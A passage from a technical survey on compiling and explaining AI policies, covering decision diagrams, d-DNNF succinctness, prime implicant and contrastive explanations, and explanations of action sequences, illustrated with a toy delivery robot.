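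It is easy to count the states that satisfy a d-DNNF. Each literal is true in half of all states. At an "and" gate we multiply the inputs' fractions, because the inputs share no variables. At an "or" gate we add them, because no state makes two inputs true. For the robot this gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, or four of the eight states. Adding the fractions for the three prime implicants gives 3/4, or six states, because it counts 101 and 111 twice.

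The calculation also tests whether facts force an action. With b = d = 1, the fractions are 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 1, so the robot always charges. With only d = 1, they are 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 3/4, so the robot drives in the remaining quarter of the states at the dock, which is the single state 001.

OBDDs are especially convenient for comparing policies. If two diagrams use the same variable order, the policies agree exactly when the diagrams match. If they don't match, Bryant's algorithm combines them into a diagram of the states where the policies differ, in time roughly proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes. If retraining produced a robot that charges exactly when its battery is low, the combined diagram would represent 011 and 110, the two suspicious states from the first section. Darwiche and Marquis had a randomized polynomial-time test of whether two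 d-DNNFs agree, but no deterministic one.

### How large the forms get

One form is at least as succinct as another if every formula in the second has an equivalent in the first that is at most polynomially larger. This concerns only whether a small equivalent exists. Finding it may still be hard. Write A < B when A is strictly more succinct than B, and let DNNF be the form that keeps decomposability but drops determinism. Leaving out some forms, the map gives two chains:

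DNNF < d-DNNF < OBDD

DNNF < DNF < list of all prime implicants

Neither OBDD nor DNF is more succinct than the other, because some functions have a small OBDD but no small DNF, and for others the reverse is true.

Most of these results hold without any assumption. Darwiche and Marquis proved two of them, that some small DNNFs have no small d-DNNF and that some small CNFs have no small DNNF, by assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, meaning that further alternations of "there exists" and "for all" keep adding power. Later proofs removed the assumption. Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity*, proved that some functions with small DNNFs have only exponentially large d-DNNFs. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) had already proved the CNF result, even for CNFs that contain all of their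 shortest possible clauses. If such a CNF describes when a policy charges, negating its clauses gives the prime implicants of driving, the opposite action. A policy can therefore have a short, complete list of reasons for driving but no small DNNF for charging, and so no small DNF, d-DNNF or OBDD for charging either.

Parity is the standard example of a function whose list of terms grows exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose a robot with ten on-off sensors charges when an odd number of them are on and drives otherwise. Flipping any sensor changes the action, so every explanation must include all ten readings. Each of the 2⁹ = 512 charging states is therefore a separate prime implicant with ten literals, as is each of the 512 driving states. With n sensors, each action has 2ⁿ⁻¹ prime implicants. (Darwiche and Marquis print 2ⁿ, which is the number of all states.) An OBDD is much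 smaller because its nodes only record whether the number of "on" sensors so far is odd or even. It has one node for the first sensor and two for each later one, or 2n − 1 in total, which is 19 for ten sensors.

In other functions the variable order decides everything. Take

(x₁∧y₁) ∨ (x₂∧y₂) ∨ … ∨ (xₙ∧yₙ)

with n = 10. If the diagram tests each x next to its partner y, it needs 20 decision nodes, because once a pair has failed, its values no longer matter. If it tests all the x variables first, every combination of their values leaves a different function of the y variables, and there are 2¹⁰ combinations. The diagram then has 2,046 decision nodes. Bryant also counts the two end points, which gives 22 against 2,048.

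The prime implicants of this function are its ten terms. But the policy takes the opposite action when at least one variable in every pair is false, so each prime implicant for that action negates one variable from each pair, giving 2¹⁰ in total. A policy may thus have ten possible reasons for one action and 1,024 for the other.

| Policy | Prime implicants of "charge" | Prime implicants of "drive" | OBDD nodes, good order | OBDD nodes, bad order |
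|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, 3 variables | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Odd number of 10 sensors on | 512 | 512 | 19 | 19 |
| Some pair on, out of 10 pairs | 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 2,046 |

Finding the best order is a hard problem, though in Bryant's experience people who understand the application can usually find an adequate one. For some functions, no order helps. Multiplying two n-bit numbers by the school method needs a circuit of about n² gates, but Bryant proved that the OBDDs for the product grow exponentially with n in every order. According to the lecture handout *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, the OBDDs for a 16-bit multiplier have 40,563,945 nodes, and each further bit multiplies that number by 2.86. At that rate, a 32-bit multiplier would need about 800 trillion nodes.

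### Why a better compiler cannot help

The minimum size of a form depends on the function, so it is the same for every compiler. Parity shows how large the gap between network and formula can be. If S is the number of sensors that are on, then

S − 2·max(0, S − 1) + 2·max(0, S − 2) − … − 2·max(0, S − 9)

equals 1 when S is odd and 0 when S is even. Ten ReLU units are therefore enough for the ten-sensor policy, while its smallest DNF has 512 terms. With 20 sensors, 20 units are enough and the DNF has 524,288 terms.

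An OBDD would solve the problem for parity, but other small networks have no small OBDD or d-DNNF. The translation that Katz and colleagues used for 3-SAT, with one ReLU per clause, turns any CNF over binary inputs into a small network, and *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) gives another polynomial-time construction, with three hidden layers. Either construction, applied to the CNFs from the 2014 result, produces small networks whose DNNFs are all exponentially large. Joining such a CNF and a parity function, on separate variables, with "and" gives a function that is not small in any of the five forms. Fixing the variables of one part to make it true leaves the other part, and fixing variables never makes any of these forms larger. A small CNF or DNF for the whole function would therefore give a small one for parity, and a small OBDD or d-DNNF would give one for the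 difficult CNF.

Could someone invent a better form? A further argument covers every form, including those that nobody has thought of yet. Take n variables and add one switch for every possible three-literal clause over them, which makes 960 switches when n = 10. Let the policy charge when all the switched-on clauses are true. For a switch s and a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, the unit

max(0, s − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

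equals 1 only when the switch is on and the clause is false, so 960 units compute the policy. The positions of the switches force the robot to drive exactly when the switched-on clauses cannot all be true together. A form that made this question easy would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem over n variables. If its size were polynomial in n, all of NP would lie in P/poly, and by a theorem of Karp and Lipton the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Few complexity theorists expect that.

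These are worst cases, and a trained policy may be far more regular. They also assume that a small network can represent the policy, but some optimal policies probably don't have even a small circuit.

Encodings avoid the blow-up by adding variables. For the parity of ten sensors, let t₂ be the parity of the first two, t₃ the parity of t₂ and the third sensor, and so on up to t₁₀. Each of the nine definitions takes four clauses, and one more clause requires t₁₀ to be true, so 37 clauses replace 512. But the easy test for forced actions no longer works, because it needs every clause to contain one of the given facts, and the last clause contains only t₁₀. A solver again has to work through the extra variables to find out what the sensor readings imply.

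The same device works for networks with continuous values. Preto and Finger (2026), in *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, translate ReLU networks into Łukasiewicz logic, where truth values range from 0 to 1 and the basic "or", written ⊕, adds two values and caps the result at 1. Formulas in this logic can only express linear pieces with whole-number coefficients, so x/3 requires an extra variable z, with the conditions z ≤ 1/3 and z ⊕ z ⊕ z = x. Extra variables also shorten large coefficients. Writing 1,000·x directly takes 1,000 copies of x, but ten new variables, each defined as double the one before, provide the powers of two that add up to 1,000. The translation stays polynomial in size, whereas two earlier ones could grow exponentially, and it substantially outperformed both on randomly generated networks. The network is still hard to query in general, because the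 translation takes polynomial time and a fast general method for querying its output would therefore also solve the NP-hard queries about the original network.

### Networks and policies that researchers have compiled

The most detailed results for networks are in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020), which compiles networks whose units output only 0 or 1. Each unit outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, so an OBDD for it only needs to track the running sum. There may be about 2^(n/2) sums to distinguish when the n inputs have arbitrary weights, but if the weights are whole numbers, the number of nodes is at most proportional to n·W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The compiler then combines the units, layer by layer, into a sentential decision diagram (SDD). SDDs are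 a type of d-DNNF that includes OBDDs, and they can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs.

Shi and colleagues trained small image networks to tell apart two handwritten digits in 256-pixel black-and-white pictures. A network for 0 and 1, with 98.74% accuracy, compiled to 5,900 nodes. Two networks for 1 and 2, which differed only in their random starting weights, compiled to 1,298 and 203 nodes. They had similar accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%, but on average over all 2²⁵⁶ possible pictures, it took 11.77 pixel changes to alter the first network's answer and only 3.62 to alter the second's. Computing such an average requires counting, and questions of this kind justify compiling.

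The precision of the weights was the bottleneck. For a single unit with 256 inputs, the OBDD grew exponentially with the number of digits in the weights, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Two digits were enough for 98.6% accuracy. Rounding the weights avoids this growth, but the compiled policy is then a surrogate unless the deployed network uses the same rounded weights.

A policy stored as a lookup table can compile into much smaller decision diagrams. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compiled the collision-avoidance tables that the ACAS Xu networks approximate. Designers had computed these tables from an MDP, so they represent an actual policy, which chooses among five advisories. There are five tables, one for each previous advisory, and each covers nearly 90 million states. Boniol and colleagues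 described each state with 30 bits, numbered so that neighbouring values differ in only one bit, and built one diagram per advisory. For one table, the first variable order gave 902,180 nodes, and automatic reordering cut this to 483,638, or about one node for every 186 states.

The diagrams reproduce the tables' advice exactly, so checking a property only requires combining diagrams and seeing whether any state remains. The networks are much less faithful. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the 45 and found that they matched the table's advice only 57% to 70% of the time in states where it prescribes a manoeuvre. The diagrams are compact because neighbouring states usually get the same advice, and a policy without that regularity might not shrink at all. A diagram with half a million nodes is also too large for anyone to read. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish languages meant for people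 from targets for compilation, and note that the most powerful targets are unsuitable for people to read.

General d-DNNF compilers can handle larger problems than SDD compilers, but still not very large ones. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), the compiler d4 can handle the rules of 6×6 Sudoku, which no SDD compiler can, but not those of the usual 9×9 puzzle. However, its output lets one weight states by probability only if the variables are independent. This is a drawback for policies, because a robot's battery level and position, for example, probably aren't independent. Onaka, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tensor Decomposition Meets Knowledge Compilation* that a newer form, tensor trains, which represent a function as a chain of matrix products, is more succinct than OBDDs and supports the same polynomial-time operations.

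Other researchers avoid compiling by training a model that is already close to logic. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used networks whose units are logic gates. Such a network is already a Boolean circuit, so they encoded it for a solver to check robustness and fairness without compiling it. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) describes how to train reinforcement learning policies in a form close to DNF and then translate them into logic programs. An ordinary DNF-like network can make several actions' formulas true in the same state, so the design has to ensure that only one action applies. Decision trees and diagrams are another option. The fixed order of an OBDD can be a drawback here, because, as *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) points out, a tree can order its tests differently on each path, which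 may give shorter sequences that are easier to follow.

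## Finding the facts that forced one decision

A prime implicant explanation is a minimal set of facts about the current state that forces the policy's action. An encoding of the policy and one solver query per state variable are enough to find one, without computing the policy's full list of prime implicants, which can be exponentially long.

### Deleting one fact at a time

The standard algorithm starts from the whole state, which forces the action, and tries to drop each variable in turn. After dropping one, it uses the solver to look for a state that matches the remaining facts but in which the policy acts differently. It restores the variable only if such a state exists. Selvey and colleagues and Bassan and colleagues both use this algorithm for trained policies.

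The delivery robot drives in state 010, where it has a full battery and a parcel and is away from the dock. The table shows the algorithm trying b first, then p, then d.

| Variable dropped | Facts still fixed | Completion where the robot charges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | p = 1, d = 0 | none | b stays out |
| p | d = 0 | 100 | p goes back |
| d | p = 1 | 011 | d goes back |

The explanation is p∧¬d, meaning the robot drives because it has a parcel and is away from the dock. If the algorithm tries removing p first, it finds that b = 0 and d = 0 also force driving, so it leaves p out. It then tries removing each of the other two variables but has to put both back, so the explanation is ¬b∧¬d.

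The final facts force the action, because the algorithm leaves out a variable only after the solver confirms that the remaining facts still force it. None of the final facts is redundant. When the algorithm tried leaving each one out, the solver found a state that matched all the other facts still in place but led to a different action. Those facts included every other fact in the final explanation, so removing any one fact would leave an explanation that no longer forces the action.

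In state 110, the robot also drives, but with a low battery. Dropping b is again harmless, while dropping p admits 100 and dropping d admits 111, where the robot charges. The only explanation is therefore p∧¬d, whatever order the facts are dropped in. It doesn't include the battery, so a low battery doesn't affect this decision to drive with a parcel, even though driving in this state strands the robot with probability 1/4. The explanation reveals this gap without any simulation, but showing that it is dangerous requires the transition probabilities.

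An unexpected fact in an explanation can be just as informative. Selvey and colleagues give the example of a policy that sends a traveller to a cash machine before a toll road, with an explanation that includes the fact that it is sunny. They argue that a seemingly irrelevant variable is a reason to question the policy if the explanation is minimal, but means little otherwise.

### Contrastive examples and the smallest explanation

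The robot charges in four states. Compared with 010, state 011 differs in d, 100 in b and p, 111 in b and d, and 101 in all three variables. A set of facts forces driving exactly when it rules out all four states, so it must contain at least one variable from each of these differences. The minimal differences, {d} and {b, p}, are the minimal contrastive examples. Any set that contains d and either b or p rules out all four states. The minimal sets that force driving are therefore {b, d} and {p, d}, the same two explanations that the deletion algorithm found.

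A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element of each. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive examples, and that the reverse also holds. The proof starts from the contradiction between the facts of the state and the claim that the policy takes another action. An explanation is a minimal set of facts that preserves this contradiction, and a contrastive example is a minimal set whose removal resolves it. In the 1980s, Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems had already shown that each of two such families consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other.

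By this duality, if changing one variable alone can change the action, that variable is in every explanation. At 010, d is such a variable. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a variable is in some explanation exactly when it is in some minimal contrastive example. At 110 the minimal contrastive examples are {p} and {d}, which confirms that b is in no explanation.

Duality also helps to find the smallest explanation, which deletion can miss because it stops at any minimal one. The method collects contrastive examples, computes a smallest set that hits all of them, and checks with the solver whether this set forces the action. If it does not, the solver's counterexample gives a new contrastive example, and the process repeats. If it does, no explanation can be smaller, because every explanation has to hit all the contrastive examples collected so far. At 010 the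 first candidate is the empty set, and the solver might return 100, which gives {b, p}. The next candidate could be {b}, for which the solver returns 011, giving {d}. The third candidate, {b, d}, forces driving. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but Bassan and colleagues report that modern optimization solvers can do it in practice, often faster than a direct search for the smallest explanation.

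Listing every explanation works in a similar way. Suppose we have found only {p, d}, which {p} hits. Changing p alone cannot change the action at 010, so the other facts, b = 0 and d = 0, must force it, and they are the missing explanation. The list is complete once every minimal hitting set of the explanations found so far is a contrastive example. Ignatiev and colleagues used duality to list all explanations for classifiers built from small decision trees on six public datasets. The average number of explanations per decision ranged from 1.8 to 59.2 across the datasets, and listing them took 0.1 to 16.9 seconds on average.

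Contrastive examples were also useful on their own. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from fake ones generated by a neural network. For one real digit, changing a single pixel was often enough to change the classifier's answer. Many of these pixels lay at the edge of the image, where the generator tends to leave a few grey pixels, and the classifier had learned to use this defect to detect fakes.

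### Counting only the states that can occur

So far, every combination of b, p and d has counted as a possible state. Suppose the robot always starts at the dock with a full battery and no parcel (001). From there, apart from the stranded state, the induced Markov chain can reach only 010, 110, 000, 100 and 001 again. The robot charges in only one of these five states, 100.

Explanations become shorter if we consider only these states. At 010, p alone now forces driving, because the robot drives in both reachable states where it has a parcel. ¬b alone is also enough. Neither explanation needs ¬d any more, because ¬d only ruled out states that never occur. The contrastive example {d} is also gone because it relied on 011, so only {b, p} remains.

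Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, proved the general pattern. When constraints limit which states can occur, every explanation computed without the constraints contains one computed with them, every contrastive example computed with them contains one computed without them, and the duality still holds. They extracted rules such as "a husband is married" from classifiers' training data and gave them to the solver as constraints. For a list of if-then rules that predicts income from census data, the smallest explanation shrank from 7.46 facts to 3.65 on average, while the smallest contrastive example grew from 1.00 to 1.60. For a neural network on the same data, explanations shrank from 7.51 facts to 3.00. The constraints also made explanations faster to compute.

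The shorter explanations are only as reliable as the constraints. The two rules about the robot's reachable states are that it never has a parcel at the dock and never has a low battery there. Yu and colleagues find which rules an explanation depends on by dropping them one at a time, as the deletion algorithm does with facts. For p at 010, only the rule about parcels remains, so the full explanation is that the robot drives because it has a parcel, given that it never has a parcel at the dock. If a person loads a parcel at the dock, the robot charges and the explanation is false. Retraining may also make the rule false, because it holds only while the policy never sends the robot to the dock with a parcel.

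Constraints can make an explanation false if they exclude a reachable state. Admitting some unreachable states may lengthen the explanation but can't make it false. Rules learned from data may exclude reachable states. The rules Yu and colleagues learned were, on average, over 99% accurate on unseen data, but not perfect.

Constraints can also create explanations that are true but misleading. At 001, being at the dock is now enough to force driving, because 001 is the only reachable state at the dock. Yet the policy would charge at the dock if the robot had a parcel or a low battery. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such explanations superfluous and remove them by comparing coverage, the set of possible states in which an explanation is true. "Full battery" also forces driving, and it covers 001, 010 and 000, while "at the dock"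 covers only 001, so only "full battery" is kept.

In one of their examples, a classifier uses a single feature, but a constraint makes that feature true exactly when enough of the others are. With 20 other features, a threshold of ten and all features true, any ten of the others form an explanation. This gives 184,756 explanations in addition to the obvious one, which is the single feature the classifier uses. Comparing coverage leaves only the obvious one, but it also makes the problem harder. Checking whether an explanation remains after the comparison is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

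Considering only the states in a log of the policy's behaviour takes less computation. Cooper and Amgoud show that finding an explanation then takes time proportional to at most m·n² for m logged states and n variables, needs no solver, and works even if nobody can inspect the policy. But the explanation is guaranteed only for the logged states. For example, a short log might contain every reachable state except 110. It would support "a low battery forces charging" at 100 and "a parcel forces driving" at 010, but these explanations contradict each other in state 110, where the battery is low and there is a parcel.

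### How hard it is to find an explanation

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A free decision diagram is like an OBDD, except that different paths may test the variables in different orders. A threshold unit outputs yes when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. #P is the class of problems of counting solutions, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula.

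| Question | Decision tree or free decision diagram | Single threshold unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts force the action? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there an explanation with at most k facts? | NP-complete | polynomial | complete for the second level of the hierarchy |
| Can changing at most k variables change the action? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
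| In how many completions does the model say yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The results for ReLU networks also apply to circuits, because each can simulate the other with only a polynomial increase in size. The deletion algorithm requires answering the first question once per variable, so it finds a minimal explanation for a tree in polynomial time, without an NP solver.

The robot's policy shows why a smallest explanation can be hard to find even for a decision tree. The tree tests p first, then d if the robot has a parcel and b if it does not. Two paths lead to "charge". The path p = 0, b = 1 differs from state 010 on p and b, and the path p = 1, d = 1 differs from it on d. These sets of differences are exactly the contrastive examples. A tree has one such set per path, so all minimal contrastive examples can be computed in polynomial time, as *On the Explanatory Power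 of Decision Trees* (2021) shows. But a smallest explanation is a smallest hitting set of these examples, and finding one is NP-hard in general. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, found the same contrast for a broader class of models that includes SDDs. For these models, an algorithm can list the shortest contrastive examples in time polynomial in the length of the list, but finding even one shortest explanation is hard.

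### Regions of states with the same action

An explanation made of facts only describes states that share those facts with the current one. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) instead uses a robustness region as the explanation, which is the set of all states reachable from the current one by changing one variable by one step at a time, without the action ever changing. It also reports minimal counterfactuals, which are the nearest states with a different action. A breadth-first search finds both exactly. It runs the policy on the current state, then on its neighbours, then on their neighbours, and goes no further from any state where the action changes. The search needs no encoding or solver, and a version for larger problems stops once it has found all the minimal counterfactuals.

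For the robot at 010, the region consists of all four driving states. It includes 001, which shares neither explanation of 010 but is connected to it through 000. The only minimal counterfactual is 011, one change away. The contrastive example {b, p} takes two changes, so it is not reported. The region therefore shows how far the action extends but gives no short reason for it.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on Taxi, a game in which a taxi on a 5×5 grid collects a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers them to another. They compared a network before training, halfway through and at the end. In a state where the taxi should pick up the passenger, the untrained network drove into a wall, and its region had nine states. Both trained versions picked up the passenger, with a region of three states. In a state where the taxi should drive south, the half-trained network drove north,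 and its region contained only that one state. The fully trained network drove south, with a region of 125 states. Training narrowed the region for an action that needs precision and widened it for general navigation, so the size of a region doesn't show whether a decision is good unless one knows which kind of action to expect.

The states in the pickup region differ only in destination, which Elashkin and Grumberg describe as irrelevant to whether a pickup is legal. But Taxi has four destinations and the region has only three states, so the policy must act differently for one destination. Every prime implicant explanation of this pickup therefore has to include the destination. The destination that changes the action is probably the landmark where the passenger is already waiting, a combination that doesn't normally occur in the game. STACHE deliberately includes unreachable states, 96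 of Taxi's 500, to probe the policy's logic. Restricting the search to reachable states might remove the destination from the explanation.

The running time grows with the size of the region, so an exact search is practical only when regions are small enough to list. The results also depend on how the user divides a state into variables, and using raw pixels as the variables would give regions that mean little to a reader.

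### Training a model to propose explanations

Each of these methods starts a new search for every decision. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to propose explanations. A witness is a set of elements that is sufficient for some outcome. The goal is to find every minimal witness using a verifier that reports only whether a set is sufficient. For a policy's decision, the elements would be facts about the state, and the verifier could be the solver.

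The reward is difficult to design. If every sufficient set earns the same reward, training does not discourage redundant elements. A penalty for size trains the model to propose only the smallest witness. Tsui and colleagues prove that no reward that scores each proposal separately can solve the problem in general, so they score proposals in groups. Any set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient, so a proposal that the verifier accepts certifies every larger set that contains it. The proposal's reward is the share of sets that it alone in the group certifies.

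Suppose the model proposes {b, p, d}, {p, d}, {b, d} and {b, p} for the robot at 010. The verifier rejects {b, p}. The full set gets no reward, because the two smaller accepted sets already certify it. Tsui and colleagues weight each set by the probability of drawing it at random when each element is included with probability 0.7. Only {p, d} certifies the set with p and d but without b, so its reward is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. By symmetry, {b, d} gets the same reward. The two minimal explanations therefore get all the reward.

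The main test used eight logical formulas with 14 variables and an average of 18.1 prime implicants each.

| Training method | Prime implicants found, of 18.1 | Share of accepted proposals that were minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only (PPO) | 0 | 0% |
| With size penalty (PPO) | 1.3 | 100% |
| With size penalty (maximum-entropy RL) | 4.3 | 12% |
| With size penalty (GFlowNet) | 4.3 | 7% |
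| Group reward of Tsui and colleagues | 12.1 | 76% |

The group reward clearly works better than the alternatives, but these formulas are too small to show a practical advantage over search. Fourteen variables have only 16,384 subsets, while training on such formulas used 36,864 verifier calls per formula in a comparison of group sizes. Checking every subset would have taken fewer calls and found all the prime implicants.

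Training makes more sense if one model can serve many cases. In a second experiment, the model learned which reaction conditions have to change for a chemical reaction to reach a target yield. It found 48% of the minimal sets for pairs of starting materials that it had not seen in training, compared with 67% for models trained separately on each pair. The data came largely from chemical rules rather than measured yields. In a third experiment, Tsui and colleagues searched for small sets of components that preserve the behaviour of a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and found an average of 8.9 sets per exam subject. Here, adding a component could make a sufficient set insufficient, so they checked only that no single component could be removed.

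None of these experiments tested the method on explaining a policy's decisions, but that task meets its main assumption, because a set of facts that forces an action still forces it when more facts are added. The solver would check that each set the model proposes forces the action, and deletion could remove any redundant facts. The model may still miss explanations, as it missed a third of the prime implicants in the main test.

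### Too many, too long, or chosen by the order

Some decisions have too many explanations for anyone to read. Suppose that a policy charges when at least ten of 20 sensors are on. If all 20 are on, any ten of them form an explanation, so there are 184,756. Comparing coverage doesn't shorten the list, because without constraints no explanation covers another. The condition "at least ten sensors are on" could replace the whole list, but an explanation has to be a conjunction of facts. Selvey and colleagues considered allowing arbitrary formulas but chose conjunctions for their simplicity, pointing out that a formula describing every state with the same action would not be very helpful. Results on the datasets of Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that the number of explanations is often manageable, though they were explaining classifiers rather than policies.

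Explanations can also be long. If a policy depends on the parity of its sensors, every explanation must include every sensor, and no algorithm can shorten it. One remedy is to require the facts to produce the action in at least a fraction δ of their completions, rather than all of them. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) treats the exact explanation as the case δ = 1. For the robot at 010, being away from the dock leads to driving in three of four completions, so ¬d alone is an explanation at δ = 0.75, as is ¬b.

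This relaxation has drawbacks. The fraction is usually computed as if all completions were equally likely, which is rarely true of the states a policy visits. Computing it is #P-complete for networks. Adding a fact can also lower the fraction. For example, the robot drives in 75% of completions with a full battery, but in only 50% of those with a full battery and a parcel. The proof that deletion gives a minimal explanation therefore no longer applies, because it assumes that adding facts never invalidates an explanation. Where reliable constraints on reachable states are available, they shorten explanations while keeping the decision certain in those states.

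The order of deletion decides which explanation a reader sees, as it did at 010. The algorithm removes a variable that it tries early whenever the others suffice, so an engineer can try obscure variables first and familiar ones last. An engineer can also test a suspicious variable by trying it first, because if the algorithm has to put it back, every explanation contains it.

But the freedom to choose among explanations also lets an operator pick a flattering one. Of the two explanations for charging at 111, "it was at the dock and its battery was low" sounds sensible, while "it was at the dock with a parcel" shows that the robot would have charged a full battery too. Publishing the facts common to all explanations would limit this choice. A fact is common to all of them if changing that variable alone can change the action, so finding these facts takes one query per variable. At 111 the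 only such fact is that the robot is at the dock. Some decisions have no common fact, and to explain them fairly the operator has to give several explanations or state how they chose one.

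## Explaining a sequence of decisions

The robot's decision to charge at 111 has two explanations. Being at the dock with a low battery (b∧d) guarantees it, and so does being at the dock with a parcel (p∧d). Charging takes the robot to 011, where it charges again, and only the parcel explanation covers both decisions. A robot that starts at the dock with a parcel must charge both times, but one that starts there with a low battery might have no parcel, in which case it would charge once and drive off. An operator who prefers the low-battery explanation can therefore use it for the first decision alone, but not for the two together.

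Two studies from 2023 show how to compute explanations for whole sequences of decisions. Selvey and colleagues allow an explanation to use only facts about the first state, whereas Bassan and colleagues allow facts about every state that the agent visited.

### Why joining explanations is not enough

Suppose the robot starts at 100, with a low battery, no parcel and away from the dock. It charges, which takes it to 001, and then drives. The only explanation for charging is b = 1 and p = 0, and the only explanation for driving is b = 0 and p = 0. The combined list of four facts is sound, because the facts about each state are enough to determine the action in that state.

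This explanation is not minimal, though. Charging fills the battery and doesn't change whether the robot has a parcel, so a robot that starts with a low battery and no parcel must have a full battery and no parcel after charging. The two facts about the second state are therefore redundant, and the whole sequence follows from the two facts about the first state.

The same thing happens in longer runs. Facts about early states determine the early actions, and these, together with the transition rules, determine many later facts. An explanation computed separately for each step counts those later facts again.

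### Facts about the first state only

Selvey and colleagues define an explanation for a sequence of n actions as a set of facts about the first state such that the policy takes the same n actions from every state that shares those facts. The "naive" test chains n copies of the network together and uses the solver to search for a starting state that shares the facts but leads to a different action at any step. This is impractical for all but short sequences because the solver has to handle all the copies at once.

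The alternative relies on the fact that, in classical planning problems, each action sets certain variables to fixed values and leaves the rest unchanged. One can therefore apply an action to an incomplete description of a state. The variables that the action sets become known, and the others stay as they were, known or unknown. Applying the first action a₁ to a set of facts z₁ gives z₂, applying a₂ to z₂ gives z₃, and so on. The theorem is that z₁ explains the sequence a₁, …, aₙ exactly when each zᵢ explains the single action aᵢ.

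The first half of the proof shows that if every zᵢ forces aᵢ, then any starting state that shares z₁ leads to a state that shares z₂, then to one that shares z₃, and the policy takes the same action each time. The second half rules out false alarms, where a state shares z₃ but gets a different action, yet the sequence can't reach it from any starting state that shares z₁. This never happens, because one can work backwards from any state that shares z₃, undoing each action by giving the variables it set the values they had in the earlier description, or any suitable values if they were unknown. The check therefore needs n queries about one copy of the network instead of one query about n copies.

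To find a minimal explanation, the algorithm tries deleting each variable in turn, as it does for a single decision, but now checks the actions one after another. If the solver finds a state with a different action at any step, the algorithm puts the variable back. If an action sets the variable, the algorithm can stop checking early, because from then on the variable has the same value whether or not we knew it at the start. For n actions and m variables, the algorithm needs at most n×m queries.

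For the robot's run from 100, that limit is six queries, but three are enough. Without b, the state could be 000, where the robot drives, so we put b back. Without p, it could be 110, where the robot also drives, so we put p back. Without d, the robot still has to charge. Charging sets d to 1 whatever its value was, so we can leave d out without checking the second action.

A fact can be irrelevant to the first action but essential to a later one. This is how "sunny" gets into the explanation in the toll-road example. The traveller, Yvette, starts at home on a sunny Friday with no cash and no pass, and her policy has four rules:

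1. If she has passed the toll gate, or has a pass or cash, she drives towards her destination.
2. Otherwise, if she is not at the cash machine, she drives there.
3. Otherwise, if it is sunny, she withdraws cash.
4. Otherwise, she buys a pass online.

The algorithm drops "Friday" because the remaining facts still force the same decisions. When it drops "sunny", the remaining facts still force Yvette to drive to the cash machine, so an explanation of that decision alone would omit the weather. But the solver then finds a rainy state in which she buys a pass instead once she is there, so the algorithm puts "sunny" back. The explanation reveals a strange policy in which, when it rains, Yvette drives to a cash machine to buy something online.

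A sequence can also be endless. Selvey and colleagues note that if a policy gets stuck in a loop of L steps, explaining the first L × |S| actions is enough, where |S| is the number of states. For the robot at 011, a shorter argument works. The facts p = 1 and d = 1 force it to charge and still hold afterwards, so they explain why it charges forever and never delivers the parcel.

### Results on four planning problems

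Selvey and colleagues tested the algorithm on policies for four standard planning domains. They computed explanations only where the policy reached its goal within 150 steps.

| Domain | Problems | Solved by the policy | Of these, explained | Actions per plan | Solver calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2–10 blocks | 90 | 71% | 100% | 2–26 | 17–2,176 |
| Gripper, 1–15 balls | 15 | 100% | 93% | 3–41 | 16–1,442 |
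| n-Puzzle on a 2×2 grid | 11 | 100% | 100% | 1–6 | not given |
| Parking, 2 cars and 2–4 kerbs | 22 | 55% | 100% | 1–6 | not given |

Every explanation was shorter than the full list of input facts. In Gripper, most explanations contained only the positions of the robot and the balls, a quarter of the facts. Such fractions can make explanations seem more selective than they are, because some inputs include facts that no explanation needs. The n-Puzzle inputs, for example, include facts about which squares are neighbours, and these never change.

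The naive method was 5 to 10 times slower. It worked on the short plans of n-Puzzle and Parking but failed on Gripper with more than four balls and on the largest Blocksworld problems. The order of deletion only moderately affected the size of the explanations and the running time, except in Parking.

The algorithm spent nearly all of its time on solver queries, which generally became harder as it removed more facts, because the solver had more states to rule out. The theorem limits the number of queries but does not make any of them easier.

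### Facts about every visited state

Bassan and colleagues explain a k-step run with a list of k sets of facts, one for each visited state. Some of the sets can be empty. The explanation is valid if every run that obeys the transition rules and shares these facts has the same k actions.

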